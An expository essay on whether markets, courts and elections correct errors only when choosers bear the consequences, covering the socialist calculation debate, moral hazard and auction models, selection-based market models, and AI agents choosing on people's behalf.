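# Whether corrective feedback requires participants who bear the consequences of their choices

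## What corrective feedback is and what it means to bear a consequence

Corrective feedback is a process by which the bad result of a choice changes later choices, or changes who gets to choose. People most often attribute it to markets, courts and elections. These institutions don't prevent mistakes, but their defenders claim that mistakes made within them tend not to last. The usual explanation is that the people who choose also suffer when they choose badly. A rival explanation is that hard limits on spending and the removal of losers could correct mistakes even if the people choosing didn't suffer. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when people buy their own dinner, but the difference matters when somebody else, or a computer program, chooses for them.

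### A bakery, an appeal and an election

A woman buys a loaf each morning from the bakery on her street. One week the bread is stale. She notices because she eats it, and the next Monday she walks two streets further to another shop. The baker probably never notices one lost customer, but if thirty leave, takings drop. The baker then either finds and fixes the problem or fails to pay the rent and closes, and either way less stale bread is sold in the neighbourhood.

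The error has passed through four steps: the result is bad, someone notices, a choice changes, and the producer adapts or closes. Any step can fail. The flour may contain something nobody can taste, there may be no second bakery, or the baker may see sales fall without learning why, because customers who simply leave give no reason. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that customers can complain ("voice") as well as leave ("exit"), and a customer who complains gives a reason. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a formal model in which voice is more likely in concentrated markets, where a few firms make most of the sales. They tested it on tweets to major US airlines and found that the tweets increased when quality fell.

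In a court the same steps involve more people. Suppose a judge misreads a contract and orders the wrong company to pay. The company knows the contract well and stands to lose money, so it appeals, and a higher court reverses the decision. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) explains this arrangement by the information litigants have about erroneous decisions. A right of appeal lets society use that information at low cost, because the higher court hears only the cases that someone brings to it. On this account, it also makes sense for the losing litigant to start the appeal, rather than for the higher court to look for mistakes.

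The prospect of an appeal can influence an adjudicator's decision even if no appeal occurs. In the basic model of *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives*, the threat of review leads adjudicators to make decisions that forestall an appeal. When they are unsure whether the loser will appeal, they sometimes fail to forestall one, and appeals occur. The threat puts pressure on the adjudicator even though the litigant bears the loss from a wrong ruling.

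Karl Popper's essay for The Economist, *From the archives* (1988), gives the classic statement for elections. Popper proposed replacing the old question of who should rule with the question of how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was dismissal by majority vote. He claimed only that people who have lived under a government and "felt its repercussions" have at least some qualification to judge it, not that majorities are usually right. The last step resembles the baker's, in that a defeated party in a two-party system tends to take its defeat seriously and look for new ideas. A year earlier, in Der Spiegel's *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), Popper wrote that parties must from time to time learn from their mistakes or "go under". He added that a government voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, even before any vote.

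Popper argued that this chain could break even where everyone votes freely, because coalitions under proportional representation blur responsibility. A party that loses five or ten per cent of its vote can find a small partner and stay in government, and voters get used to holding nobody responsible. The voters in his example notice the bad result and change their votes, but the government stays because nothing connects the changed votes to anyone's removal. One can accept this point about the mechanism without sharing his preference for two parties.

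### Four meanings of having something at stake

In all three cases, it is natural to say that the system works because somebody has something at stake. Having "something at stake" can refer to at least four different conditions, and people often shift from one to another when they argue about corrective feedback.

Bearing a consequence can mean that the result of a decision falls on the chooser. The chooser is whoever makes the decision, such as a buyer, trader, litigant, judge, voter or AI agent, and the bearer is whoever gains or loses by it. A stake, in the strict sense, is the part of the result that falls on the chooser, so a chooser has a stake to the extent that chooser and bearer are the same. Having a stake implies nothing about anyone's state of mind. A rich man who pays a bank fee every month without reading his statement has a stake in his choice of bank.

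Bearing a consequence can also mean caring about it. A stake is motivating if the prospect of it changes the choice, so the rich man's bank fee is not a motivating stake, because it doesn't affect what he does. A person can also care without having a stake, as when a nurse worries about a patient whose recovery will earn her nothing. The argument that choosers must "have skin in the game" usually works only if they care about the outcome, though it is often stated only in terms of who takes the loss.

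In a third sense, a chooser bears a consequence when each loss leaves it with less to spend. A gambler who starts with $100 and bets a tenth of what he holds in every round has about $48 left after seven straight losses, so his eighth bet moves the odds less than his first did. This is true whatever his state of mind, and it would also be true of a computer program. It requires only a budget constraint, a limit that stops a chooser from spending more than it holds.

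The last meaning of bearing a consequence is being replaced after enough losses. When voters dismiss a minister, someone else takes the office, even if the minister leaves happy and with a good pension. Losing resources and being replaced are both forms of selection, in which people who lose control fewer resources afterwards or are replaced, whether or not they respond to the loss. Economists have built models of markets that rely only on selection and budget constraints.

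The baker satisfies all four conditions. Bad bread costs him money, he minds the loss, each bad month leaves him less to spend on flour, and eventually another tenant takes over the shop. His customer satisfies only two. She gets the stale loaf and dislikes it, but the price of a loaf barely reduces what she can spend, and no one will replace her as the person who buys her bread. A wrong ruling costs a trial judge no money, and she usually keeps her seat after a reversal, so if the threat of appeal disciplines her, it must work through something else she cares about, such as her reputation or her own standards. The rest of this report is about which of the four conditions each institution needs, and whether another condition could substitute for one that is missing.

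### When the person who chooses does not eat the bread

The shopper at the bakery chooses the loaf, eats it, and can go elsewhere tomorrow. The same person need not fill all three roles.

Suppose the owner of a care home lives in another city and hires a buyer to order the food. The buyer chooses the bakery, and only the owner can dismiss him or change his instructions. When the bread turns stale, the residents know at once but have no say in the order. The owner could fix the problem but never tastes the bread. The buyer could switch suppliers that afternoon but has no reason to, since he eats at home and earns the same salary either way. The bakery keeps the contract and sees no sign of a problem in its sales. Everyone involved may be sensible, but the bad result still reaches only the residents.

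Economists call the owner the principal, the person for whom a decision is made, and the buyer the agent, the person or program that makes it. Much of the trouble in the care home is an ordinary principal-agent problem, but the residents complicate it because they bear most of the consequences and are neither principal nor agent.

The owner can repair the chain in several ways, and they restore different things. If she docks the buyer's pay for each complaint, she gives him a stake that will probably motivate him. If she dismisses buyers whose residents complain, she relies on replacement, which would work to some extent even if buyers didn't care about being dismissed. She could hire a buyer who cares about the residents' meals even though he bears none of the loss. She could also let the residents choose the bakery themselves. The first two remedies need the residents' complaints to reach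 her, and the third needs them to reach the buyer.

### Why AI raises the question

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "proxy consumer" for an AI system that recommends purchases or makes them on a person's behalf. Because nobody can specify human preferences perfectly, the AI's choices differ from what the person wants, and the person may end up with a worse basket of goods even at fixed market prices. According to the paper, these mistakes would not distort the wider market if each consumer had only a small effect on prices and the mistakes were independent of each other and averaged out to zero. The independence condition may well not hold if many shoppers use copies of the same model, since the copies could make the same mistake at the same time.

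The arrangement is already being tried. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) reports that the first live agent marketplaces combine tests of the agents with rules for registration, rate limits and failed deals, and researchers have run trials in which AI agents bargain for people who are not present. The paper argues that human participation would remain necessary however capable the agents became, because people are still affected and have purposes and rights of their own. On this view, AI agents may make the choices while people still bear the consequences. Whether an AI agent has anything to lose, or would act differently if it did, is a separate question that experiments can partly answer.

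*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People influence them explicitly by voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second influence is implicit and more important in the paper's account: these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly and keep going. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken together, even if no AI system seizes power. It is enough for firms and governments that hand work to machines to outcompete those that do not.

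Their everyday example is a cup of coffee. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas, mostly pursuing their own interests, keep the supply going. The economy responds to her wish for coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. If she lost her wage, her preferences would stop counting in the market, however much she wanted coffee.

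Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, are the closest thing to a test of this argument. They need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

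The explicit channel is corrective feedback like the shopper's, where people notice a bad result and choose differently. The implicit channel is closer to selection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past systems, however brutal, depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Such a collapse does not depend on anyone's good intentions. Competition alone would not preserve this protection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, takes up the same argument and considers teams of humans and AI whose output drifts away from the values that people working alone would express. If those teams are cheaper or more capable, they win anyway, because selection still operates but favours whatever the market pays for.

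The argument is mostly conceptual. Kulveit and colleagues cite US figures, with consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and labour's share at around 60%. These figures show how heavily the present economy relies on people, but not that this reliance makes the economy serve them. Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because no one has ever seen its absence. This also makes it hard to test. Rentier states provide a little evidence, but even they need human officials and guards.

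In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism of the argument. He credits these gradual scenarios with bringing economics, politics and culture into the discussion of AI risk, but argues that they leave the social mechanisms underspecified. In his reading, their feedback loops only reinforce the risk, and the public does nothing as society declines. He takes history as evidence that people fight back, citing English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters who more recently demanded protective rules on AI. He also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent disempowerment.

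The charge is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* addresses the objection that states, markets and cultures might keep one another in check. It answers that influence between them can run either way, as when tobacco companies used money to shape policy and public attitudes. State redistribution may even make matters worse, because citizens who live on government support lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. The paper thus offers a substantive argument about institutions, but it has much less to say about organised resistance, beyond suggesting that AI surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective.

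*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. In its account, institutions that allocate resources to whatever is most salient come to treat human deliberation as a slow, resource-intensive bottleneck. They delegate more, people lose the skill to contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. This partly addresses the complaint about missing mechanisms, but not the complaint about missing opposition, since every step pushes in the same direction.

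Jedlička largely admits the limits of his case. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, present-day protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and unrest that a government suppresses may entrench the existing order. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before any revolt interrupts it. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to expect that correction would arrive in time.

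His examples also suggest that having a stake in a decision is not enough to influence it. The textile workers of 1811 bore the loss, cared about it intensely and were growing poorer, but the looms stayed because the workers had no reliable way to change the decisions of the people who owned them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would put most of humanity in that position, because withholding work puts less pressure on a system that no longer depends on it.

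## The argument that choosers must stand to lose

The textile workers of 1811 had a great deal at stake but no control over the looms. The manager of a state-owned factory is in the opposite position. He decides what the factory buys and makes, but none of the money is his. In the socialist calculation debate, economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether such a manager could do the job well. One side made the classic case that choosers must stand to lose.

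The argument began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, whose reasoning in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) was mostly about arithmetic. A planner deciding whether to build a railway has to weigh labour, iron, coal and machines against the cheaper transport it will bring. He can only add these up in money, and iron and machines only have money prices if separate owners trade them. If the state owns them all, the planner can't tell whether the railway is worth building. This problem doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Mises granted, for the sake of argument, that everyone under socialism might work as hard as people do under competition, and thought the problem would remain.

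He dealt with motives separately. A manager without property, he wrote, is only "morally responsible" for a loss, whereas an owner has to feel it himself. Offering the manager a share of the profits would not solve this, because he would gain money when things went well but lose only his good name when they went badly. The state would then have even more reason to limit what he could decide alone. If it made him ask a committee, decisions would become cautious, since committees are rarely bold.

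### Lange's market without owners

The best-known reply came from the Polish economist Oskar Lange, in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37). Lange accepted that planners need prices but denied that the prices have to come from trade between owners. *Oskar Lange and the "Competitive Solution"* (Huerta de Soto, 2014), a detailed and hostile account, quotes the important step in his argument, that a manager needs to know only the terms on which he can get one thing rather than another. Lange reasoned that firms in a competitive market take prices as given and adjust to them, so managers could do the same with prices announced by a planning board.

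Under Lange's scheme people buy consumer goods and choose jobs freely, while the board sets the prices of everything else. *Were the Socialists really wrong about Economic Planning?* (MacKenzie, 2004) quotes the two rules Lange gave managers. Each plant must choose the inputs and scale of output that minimize its average cost, and each industry must produce exactly as much as it can sell at a price equal to average cost. Lange meant the first rule to replace the pursuit of profit and the second to replace the entry and exit of firms.

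Suppose the board sets the price of copper too low. Factories order 1,200 tonnes, but the mines have only 1,000. The board sees the shortage and raises the price until orders match supply, as managers who have to keep costs down switch to aluminium where they can. This is corrective feedback, and nobody has lost any money of their own. Lange claimed that any mistake by the board would show itself "by a physical surplus or shortage".

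As MacKenzie points out, Mises had conceded part of this in 1920. If an authority that hands out cigars and cigarettes gets their relative value wrong, one will pile up in its stores, and it can adjust. Mises denied that the same method would work for machines, mines and railways. An unsold pile of hammers shows that the price is too high or that the factory makes too many, but not whether somebody should have built a different factory five years earlier.

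Huerta de Soto traces the idea of competition without owners, which Lange later proposed, to Eduard Heimann. In 1922 Heimann imagined "friendly competition" between the managers of state monopolies, each instructed to charge what its goods cost to make. Mises objected in 1924 that this instruction is circular, because costs are themselves the prices of inputs. Lange's procedure has an answer to this objection, since the board starts from existing prices and corrects them one shortage at a time. But the answer depends on people reporting shortages honestly and looking for cheaper methods because a rule tells them to.

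### Why Mises thought the managers would only be playing

Mises discussed schemes of this kind in *Human Action* (1949; 2007 edition). He argued that trial and error works only if people can recognise success. A man who has lost his wallet can search one place after another because he'll know the wallet when he sees it. A business owner recognises success by profit, and nobody can calculate profit without prices for the inputs. In Mises's view, socialists who wanted managers to behave as though they were in a market were asking people to "play market as children play war".

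One objection is that capitalism already relies on managers who risk other people's money, so a director could serve society as carefully as he serves shareholders. Mises gave two different answers. In 1920 he said that successful directors do have a stake, because they own shares or hope to, speculate in the company's stock, and expect to pass on some of their influence to their heirs. In *Human Action* he said that the director hardly matters, because he carries out a limited task inside a structure that others have built by founding firms, closing them, lending and refusing to lend. Those others are investors and speculators who "expose their own wealth, their own destiny", and Mises thought it impossible to imitate them with public money.

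The second answer is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how directors are paid. But it concedes that many choosers in a working market can have little at stake, provided that someone above them has a lot at stake and can move the capital elsewhere. The buyer for the care home might then choose well enough on a flat salary if the owner lost money whenever residents left. Some Austrian economists now use Mises's objection against trade between AI agents, and the same concession seems to apply there.

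Mises's best illustration is a state bank that lends to whichever manager offers the highest interest. The managers own nothing, so they run no risk by promising too much, and Mises expected the money to go to the most reckless. Suppose two managers want to borrow 100. One has a project certain to return 110, so she can promise at most 10% interest. The other has a project that returns 200 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, an average of 60. If he repays only when the project succeeds, he can promise 90% interest and still expect a profit, so he wins the loan.

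If the bank now requires each borrower to pledge 50 of their own savings, the gambler loses the pledge with probability 0.7, an expected loss of 35. The most he could promise to repay and still break even is about 83, which is less than the loan, so he drops out. A borrower who didn't mind losing his savings would stay in, but he would probably lose them on the first attempt and have nothing left to pledge for a second.

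The pledge therefore works in two ways, as a motivating stake and as a limit on bids, and Austrian writers differ about which one matters. Mises stressed the stake, arguing that bidders without property have nothing to hold them back. Mises Daily's *The Nature of Socialism*, a later restatement, argues instead for a budget constraint. It compares public managers to children who bid at an auction with no funds. Their bids carry no information because nothing limits them, and the essay identifies this as the problem, rather than a lack of incentives. Mises also wrote that the market tests entrepreneurs every day and eliminates those who fail. This is selection, which the economist Armen Alchian later made the centre of his own account of markets.

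If the limit is what matters, the bidders may not have to be private owners. Denis (2014), in *Economic calculation*, argues that calculation requires "several control", in which many separate parties control their own resources, and that publicly owned enterprises could meet this condition. He reports searching Mises's early works for an argument that the owners must be private and finding only assertions. That seems a little unfair, since the 1920 essay does give the reason that an owner feels the loss. But that is a reason to expect careful management, and Denis is right that it doesn't show why prices couldn't form between public enterprises. A state could give each enterprise its own capital and close those that lost it. A defender of private ownership would have to argue that the state wouldn't close them, or that managers would be careless until it did.

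### What Hayek's argument needs

People often confuse Mises's case with that of Friedrich Hayek, the younger Austrian economist who took up the debate after him. Hayek did raise the question of motives. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek asked in his 1940 reply to Lange what would motivate the heads of enterprises, what would stop them from cheating, and how many inspectors the state would need to check their sums. But economists mostly remember Hayek for a different argument, which he set out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945).

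The argument starts from the fact that nobody has all the information an economy needs. A shipping agent knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and an engineer knows that one machine stands idle on Thursdays. Much of this information changes too quickly, or is too tied to its circumstances, for anyone to send it to a central office as statistics. Hayek uses tin to show how prices help with this problem. Suppose a mine fails, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price of tin goes up, and people who use tin use less of it. Those who know of substitutes switch to them, so the prices of the substitutes rise too. Very few of these people need to know why tin became scarce.

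Nobody in Hayek's tin example has to suffer a loss for choosing badly. The argument requires people who know local facts and are free to act on them, and prices that change when they act. The tin users must also have some reason to care what tin costs, but a fixed budget or Lange's instruction to keep costs down would give them one. Hayek mentions inducements towards the end of the essay, but as a further part of the problem rather than as the explanation of how prices carry information.

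Hayek's objection to Lange was about speed and detail. In a passage MacKenzie quotes, Hayek accepts that a board could find the right prices by trial and error if conditions stayed roughly constant. But conditions change, and a board that sets prices for a whole country will lag behind people who agree on a new price as soon as something changes.

There is good reason to think that knowledge and stakes go together in practice. Somebody has to find out about the half-empty ship, and perhaps nobody will bother unless there is money in it. Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, similarly argued that planners would lack any incentive to notice opportunities, and MacKenzie considers Lange's neglect of the profit motive his more serious mistake. This is a reason to offer a gain to whoever finds something useful, but it gives little support for making anyone bear the loss from an error.

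Lange never settled the matter. Kowalik (1987) reports in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that Lange promised Hayek an answer in 1940 and gave one about 25 years later. By 1945 he had told his publisher that the original study was too far from his present views to revise. Kowalik thinks the most likely explanation is that Lange had moved towards a mixed economy with a real market.

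### Being wrong at no cost

The American economist Thomas Sowell extended the argument beyond socialism. In *Knowledge and Decisions* (1980), which builds on Hayek's essay, he argued that the first thing to ask about any decision is who will make it, under what incentives, and what will correct it if it turns out to be wrong. In *Intellectuals and Society* (2009), he applied this to people who deal in ideas, complaining that they have great influence over decisions but face no consequences for being wrong. An engineer's career ends if his building falls down, however much other engineers admire the design, while a writer whose policy fails can keep both his post and his reputation because the people who judge him are other writers.

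The word "price" covers several things here. The engineer loses money and clients, and he probably also minds that the building fell. A chess player who practises against a computer suffers no penalty for her blunders but still learns from them, because she sees them at once and wants to win. The writer might not correct himself even if he were penalised for being wrong, if the policy took twenty years to fail and the failure had a dozen other possible causes. Sowell is therefore describing two problems, the lack of a stake and slow or unclear feedback, and adding a stake would not fix the second.

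*The Skin in the Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and Constantine Sandis, concentrates on the case where feedback is worst, which is when choices nearly always turn out well but very occasionally end in disaster. Suppose a fund follows a strategy that earns $1 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses $200 million in the other. On average it loses about $1 million a year. A manager who takes a tenth of the gains and none of the losses still expects to make $99,000 a year, and he has a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss. If he does, his investors will see steady profit and may well give him more money.

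Removing people with poor records doesn't help here, because for a long time the reckless manager's record is better than a careful one's. If he has to bear a tenth of the losses, his expected income from the strategy falls to about minus $101,000 a year, and he will leave it alone if he understands the risk. If he doesn't understand it, the prospect of loss can't influence him, but the eventual disaster will ruin him too and stop him from doing it again. Taleb and Sandis count this removal of risk-takers as a benefit of exposure separate from deterrence. They conclude that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to share in the damage, and they call this rule necessary, though perhaps not sufficient.

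Calling exposure "necessary" is too strong, because investors who could see the strategy could forbid it, and an honest manager would have told them about it. The case for exposure is strongest where only the person taking the risk can see it. In practice, exposure is also limited by what the manager owns, as it was for Mises's penniless bidders. He needs $20 million to pay a tenth of the loss. If he has only $1 million, he can lose at most $1 million, and the strategy becomes attractive to him again.

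### How much care a share of the result buys

Economists call the general problem moral hazard: a chooser takes less care because someone else bears the cost of error. A small model shows how much less. Let e stand for the chooser's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. Effort yields 100e to the bearer and costs the chooser 50e² in time and trouble, so each further bit of effort is harder than the last. The chooser receives a share s of the yield. She therefore wants to make

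100se − 50e²

as large as possible. An extra unit of effort brings her 100s and costs her 100e, so she stops where the two are equal, at e = s. If she receives the whole yield she chooses e = 1, which is also the best level for the two people together. With a tenth of the stake she makes a tenth of the best effort, and with no stake she makes none.

The damage is not quite proportional to the missing stake. After subtracting the cost of the effort from the yield, the two people together gain 50 when s = 1, 37.5 when s is a half, and 9.5 when s is a tenth. Half the stake secures three quarters of the possible gain, so the first part of a stake adds more than the last. A bank that sells nearly all of every loan it makes keeps a very small stake, while a partner in a small firm may have one large enough to secure most of the gain.

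### An auction that makes honesty pay

Some rules lead people to make good choices without requiring effort. Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each participant best serves his or her own aims by reporting truthfully or acting as the rule's designers intend. The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

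Suppose a van is worth $8,000 to a plumber. If she bids $8,000 and the best rival bid is $7,000, she wins, pays $7,000 and is $1,000 better off. A bid of $9,000 would have had the same result, because her own bid doesn't set the price. A bid of $6,500 would have lost her the van and the $1,000. Now suppose the best rival bid is $8,600. Her $8,000 bid loses, and she is no worse off. If she had bid $9,000, she would have won and paid $600 more than the van is worth to her. A bid of $8,000 wins whenever the price is below what the van is worth to her and loses whenever it is above, so she doesn't need to guess what anyone else will bid.

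This depends on her wanting the van and minding the price. Suppose instead that she is choosing a van for her employer, who will deduct a tenth of the price from her pay and give her sole use of the van. Winning is still worth $8,000 to her, but each dollar of the price now costs her ten cents, so her best bid is $80,000. The auction still works as designed, and her bid reflects her real interests, but those interests now differ from her employer's. If she has no interest in the van or the price, an honest bid is no better or worse for her than any other.

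The size of the stake matters much less here than in the model of effort. If the plumber received a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the van's value and paid the same fraction of its price, she would bid exactly $8,000. Telling the truth takes no effort, so even a very small stake is enough to make her do it, provided that it covers gains and costs in the same proportion. But finding out what the van is worth does take effort, so the size of her share matters for that part of the job.

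### What these results assume

Both models require the payoff to be part of the chooser's objective, meaning whatever the chooser is trying to maximise. Mises wrote of owners who feel their losses, but the mathematics does not involve feeling. A program written to maximise an account balance meets the condition as well as an anxious shopkeeper does, while the rich man with the unread bank statements does not meet it. The models therefore show that choosers need a stake that motivates them, which is a weaker condition than a felt loss.

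They also assume that the chooser's aims differ from the bearer's. The model of effort can drop this assumption. Let m be the weight that the chooser gives to her own money, and a the weight that she gives to whatever the bearer keeps. Her best effort becomes

e = ms + a(1 − s)

so long as this is no more than 1. The ordinary self-interested chooser has m = 1 and a = 0, which gives e = s as before. A nurse who cares about her patient's recovery as much as the patient does has a = 1. With no stake at all she makes the full effort, and if she values her own money at m = 1, giving her a stake changes nothing. James Buchanan, an economist sympathetic to Mises, saw what this implies for socialism. In a remark that MacKenzie quotes, Buchanan says that even without any problem of calculation, a socialist economy would be efficient only if people could be trained to ignore the costs they personally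 face. He evidently thought this unlikely, but it is a claim about people and not a theorem.

The defender's best reply is that nobody knows in advance how much a stranger cares about the bearer (*a*). Suppose that half the applicants for a job care fully and half don't care at all, and that an interview can't tell them apart. With no stake, the first group produces a gain of 50 and the second produces nothing, for an average of 25. If everyone has half the stake, the first group still produces 50, but the second now produces 37.5, which raises the average to nearly 44. On these numbers, the stake acts as insurance against hiring someone who doesn't care about the bearer, and it does no harm if the person hired does care.

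A stake can also do harm. Take someone who cares nothing for money (m = 0) and half as much about the residents of a care home as they do themselves (a = 0.5). Without a stake, her effort is 0.5. If she receives half the yield, her effort drops to 0.25, because half the money now goes to her, who doesn't value it, instead of to the residents, whom she cares about. Real stakes have other drawbacks too. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that when results depend partly on luck, a chooser who dislikes risk should usually bear only part of them, since the bearer has to pay her for taking the risk. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), he and Paul Milgrom showed that a stake in the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest. For example, a buyer who loses pay for every complaint about the bread may discourage complaints instead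 of finding better bread.

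## Models in which errors are corrected though no one is motivated

Having money at stake can't improve the choices of someone who doesn't respond to money, but that person can still run out of it. Several economists have built models on this fact. The people in these models choose by habit or at random, and any correction comes from limits on what they can do or from losers dropping out.

### Firms that survive by luck

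Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues that profit maximisation gives an owner no rule for choosing between plans when she doesn't know what either will earn. If one plan has the higher average profit but could also lose far more, she may prefer one gamble to the other, but neither is the plan that maximises profit. Alchian therefore looks at which firms survive instead of what their owners intend. Firms stay in business if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, however their owners reached their decisions. He writes that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals.

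He illustrates this with travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might take their drivers for good planners. If the petrol moves to another road, the cars stranded there start again and the pattern of traffic changes, though no driver has changed his route.

Alchian applied this to wages. Suppose an economist asks factory owners what they do when wages rise, and they all answer that they never adjust their workforce. Factory A makes its tables with ten workers and one machine, and factory B makes the same number with four workers and five machines. A worker costs 500 a week and a machine costs 800, and each factory sells its weekly output for 7,000. A's costs are 5,800 and B's are 6,000, so both make a profit. If the wage rises to 700, A's costs rise to 7,800 and B's to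 6,800. A now loses money and eventually closes, so the average factory uses fewer workers per machine, just as it would if the owners had worked out the best response.

No one had to be motivated by a stake here, but A still had one. It closed because the loss came out of its own money. If a parent company had covered the loss each week, A would have stayed open. Alchian used random choice as an extreme case, without claiming that real owners have no aims, and then added owners who copy successful rivals and learn by trial and error. He claimed that motivation and foresight are sufficient for this kind of adjustment but not necessary. However, the adjustment can only be as good as the methods firms happen to try. If nobody had built a factory like B, the higher wage would have closed the whole industry or forced up the price of tables.

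### Shoppers who choose at random

The American economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about consumers in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Suppose a shopper has 100 a week to spend on bread and other goods, each priced at 1. She always spends it all but splits it at random, with every split equally likely, so she buys anywhere from 0 to 100 loaves and averages 50. If the price of bread doubles to 2, she can buy at most 50 loaves, and her average falls to 25, even though she pays no attention to the price.

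Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the splits need not be equally likely. If she spends an average share k of her income I on a good with price p, her average purchase is

kI / p

which falls whenever p rises. A shopper who spends 30% of her money on bread, on average, goes from 30 loaves to 15. Part of the fall happens because the higher price makes her poorer, but not all of it. Give the original shopper an income of 150, so that she can still afford her old average of 50 loaves and 50 units of other goods, and she buys 37.5 loaves on average.

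The formula assumes that k stays the same when the price changes. A snob who raises his average share from 30% to 70% because bread has become expensive will buy 35 loaves instead of 30. The result holds for averages, not for each shopper. If the random shopper makes a fresh draw each week, she has a one in four chance of buying more bread in the week after the price doubles than in the week before. Among 10,000 such shoppers choosing independently, their average purchase after the increase will almost certainly be within half a loaf of 25.

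Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) cautions that this is true if "quite rational" means that people buy less of a good when its price rises, but that it doesn't follow that goods go to those who benefit most from them. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) draws the same distinction more sharply, arguing that a market can still be orderly without rational choosers, but that economists lose their argument that its outcome is the best available. According to *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), an essay on the 1962 paper, Becker had also removed the link between what people buy and how well off they are, since a random purchase is no evidence of what the buyer wanted.

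Suppose that two bakeries charge the same price and one of them sells stale loaves. Shoppers who choose at random will buy equally from both for as long as both stay open. A price rise affects these shoppers because it reduces what they can afford, but the taste of the bread has no effect on where they shop. Becker also argued, much as Alchian did, that firms can't run at a loss for ever, so a fall in price drives out those with high costs. If stale bread is cheaper to make, the bakery selling fresh bread closes. Removing unprofitable firms helps customers only if their choices depend on what they get.

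Israel Kirzner raised a different objection, which Langlois (2009) describes in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*. Kirzner replied that Becker hadn't really eliminated rationality, because Becker's consumers take prices as given. Someone other than these consumers has to raise the price of bread when flour runs short.

### Programs that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, let random traders set the prices too. They used a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers asking prices at any time. Only the highest bid and lowest ask count. As soon as a bid meets or exceeds an ask, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price came first. In their version, each trade cancelled every other offer, so the remaining traders started again.

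*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) traces this design to experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Smith gave each human buyer a card showing a private value, the most they should pay for a unit, and told them to treat the difference between this value and the price as their profit. He gave sellers private costs in the same way. People trading under these rules soon settle close to the price at which supply equals demand.

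Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders with programs that had no memory, learned nothing and did not seek profit. Unconstrained programs picked prices at random from a fixed range. Constrained programs also picked at random, but buyers could not bid above their value and sellers could not ask for less than their cost. Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains from trade as a percentage of the largest total they could have made.

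The unconstrained programs traded at widely varying prices and wasted much of the possible gain. The constrained programs came close to 100% efficiency, about as high as human traders reach in such experiments. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes mostly from its structure rather than from the traders' motives or intelligence.

Tubaro gives an example small enough to work by hand. If each unit is treated as a separate trader, five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total gain is 15, reached when the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 trade with the sellers at 5, 3 and 1. The pairings among these six don't affect the total, and neither do the prices, which only divide the gain between buyer and seller.

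Suppose nobody can trade at a loss and no ask can exceed 11. The buyer with a value of 10 bids 7, and then the seller with a cost of 3 asks for 4. They trade at 7, the earlier price, and the gain is 10 − 3 = 7, of which the buyer gets 3 and the seller 4. The other offers lapse. Next, the buyer with a value of 8 bids 5 and the seller with a cost of 1 asks for 2, and their trade adds another 7. The remaining buyers have values of 6, 4 and 2, and the remaining sellers have costs of 9, 7 and 5, so only the buyer with a value of 6 and the seller with a cost of 5 can still trade. It may take many random offers before that buyer's bid is at least as high as that seller's ask. Their trade then adds the last 1 of possible gain, and efficiency is 100%.

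The outcome is worse if the buyer at 4 trades first with the seller at 1. He takes a unit that someone else valued more, and the total can't exceed 13, or 87%. But the no-loss rule makes such trades fairly rare, because a buyer with a high value can bid over a wider range. If the buyer at 10 and the seller at 1 make one offer each, with every permitted price equally likely, the offers cross about 40% of the time. For the buyer at 2 and the same seller, they cross 2.5% of the time.

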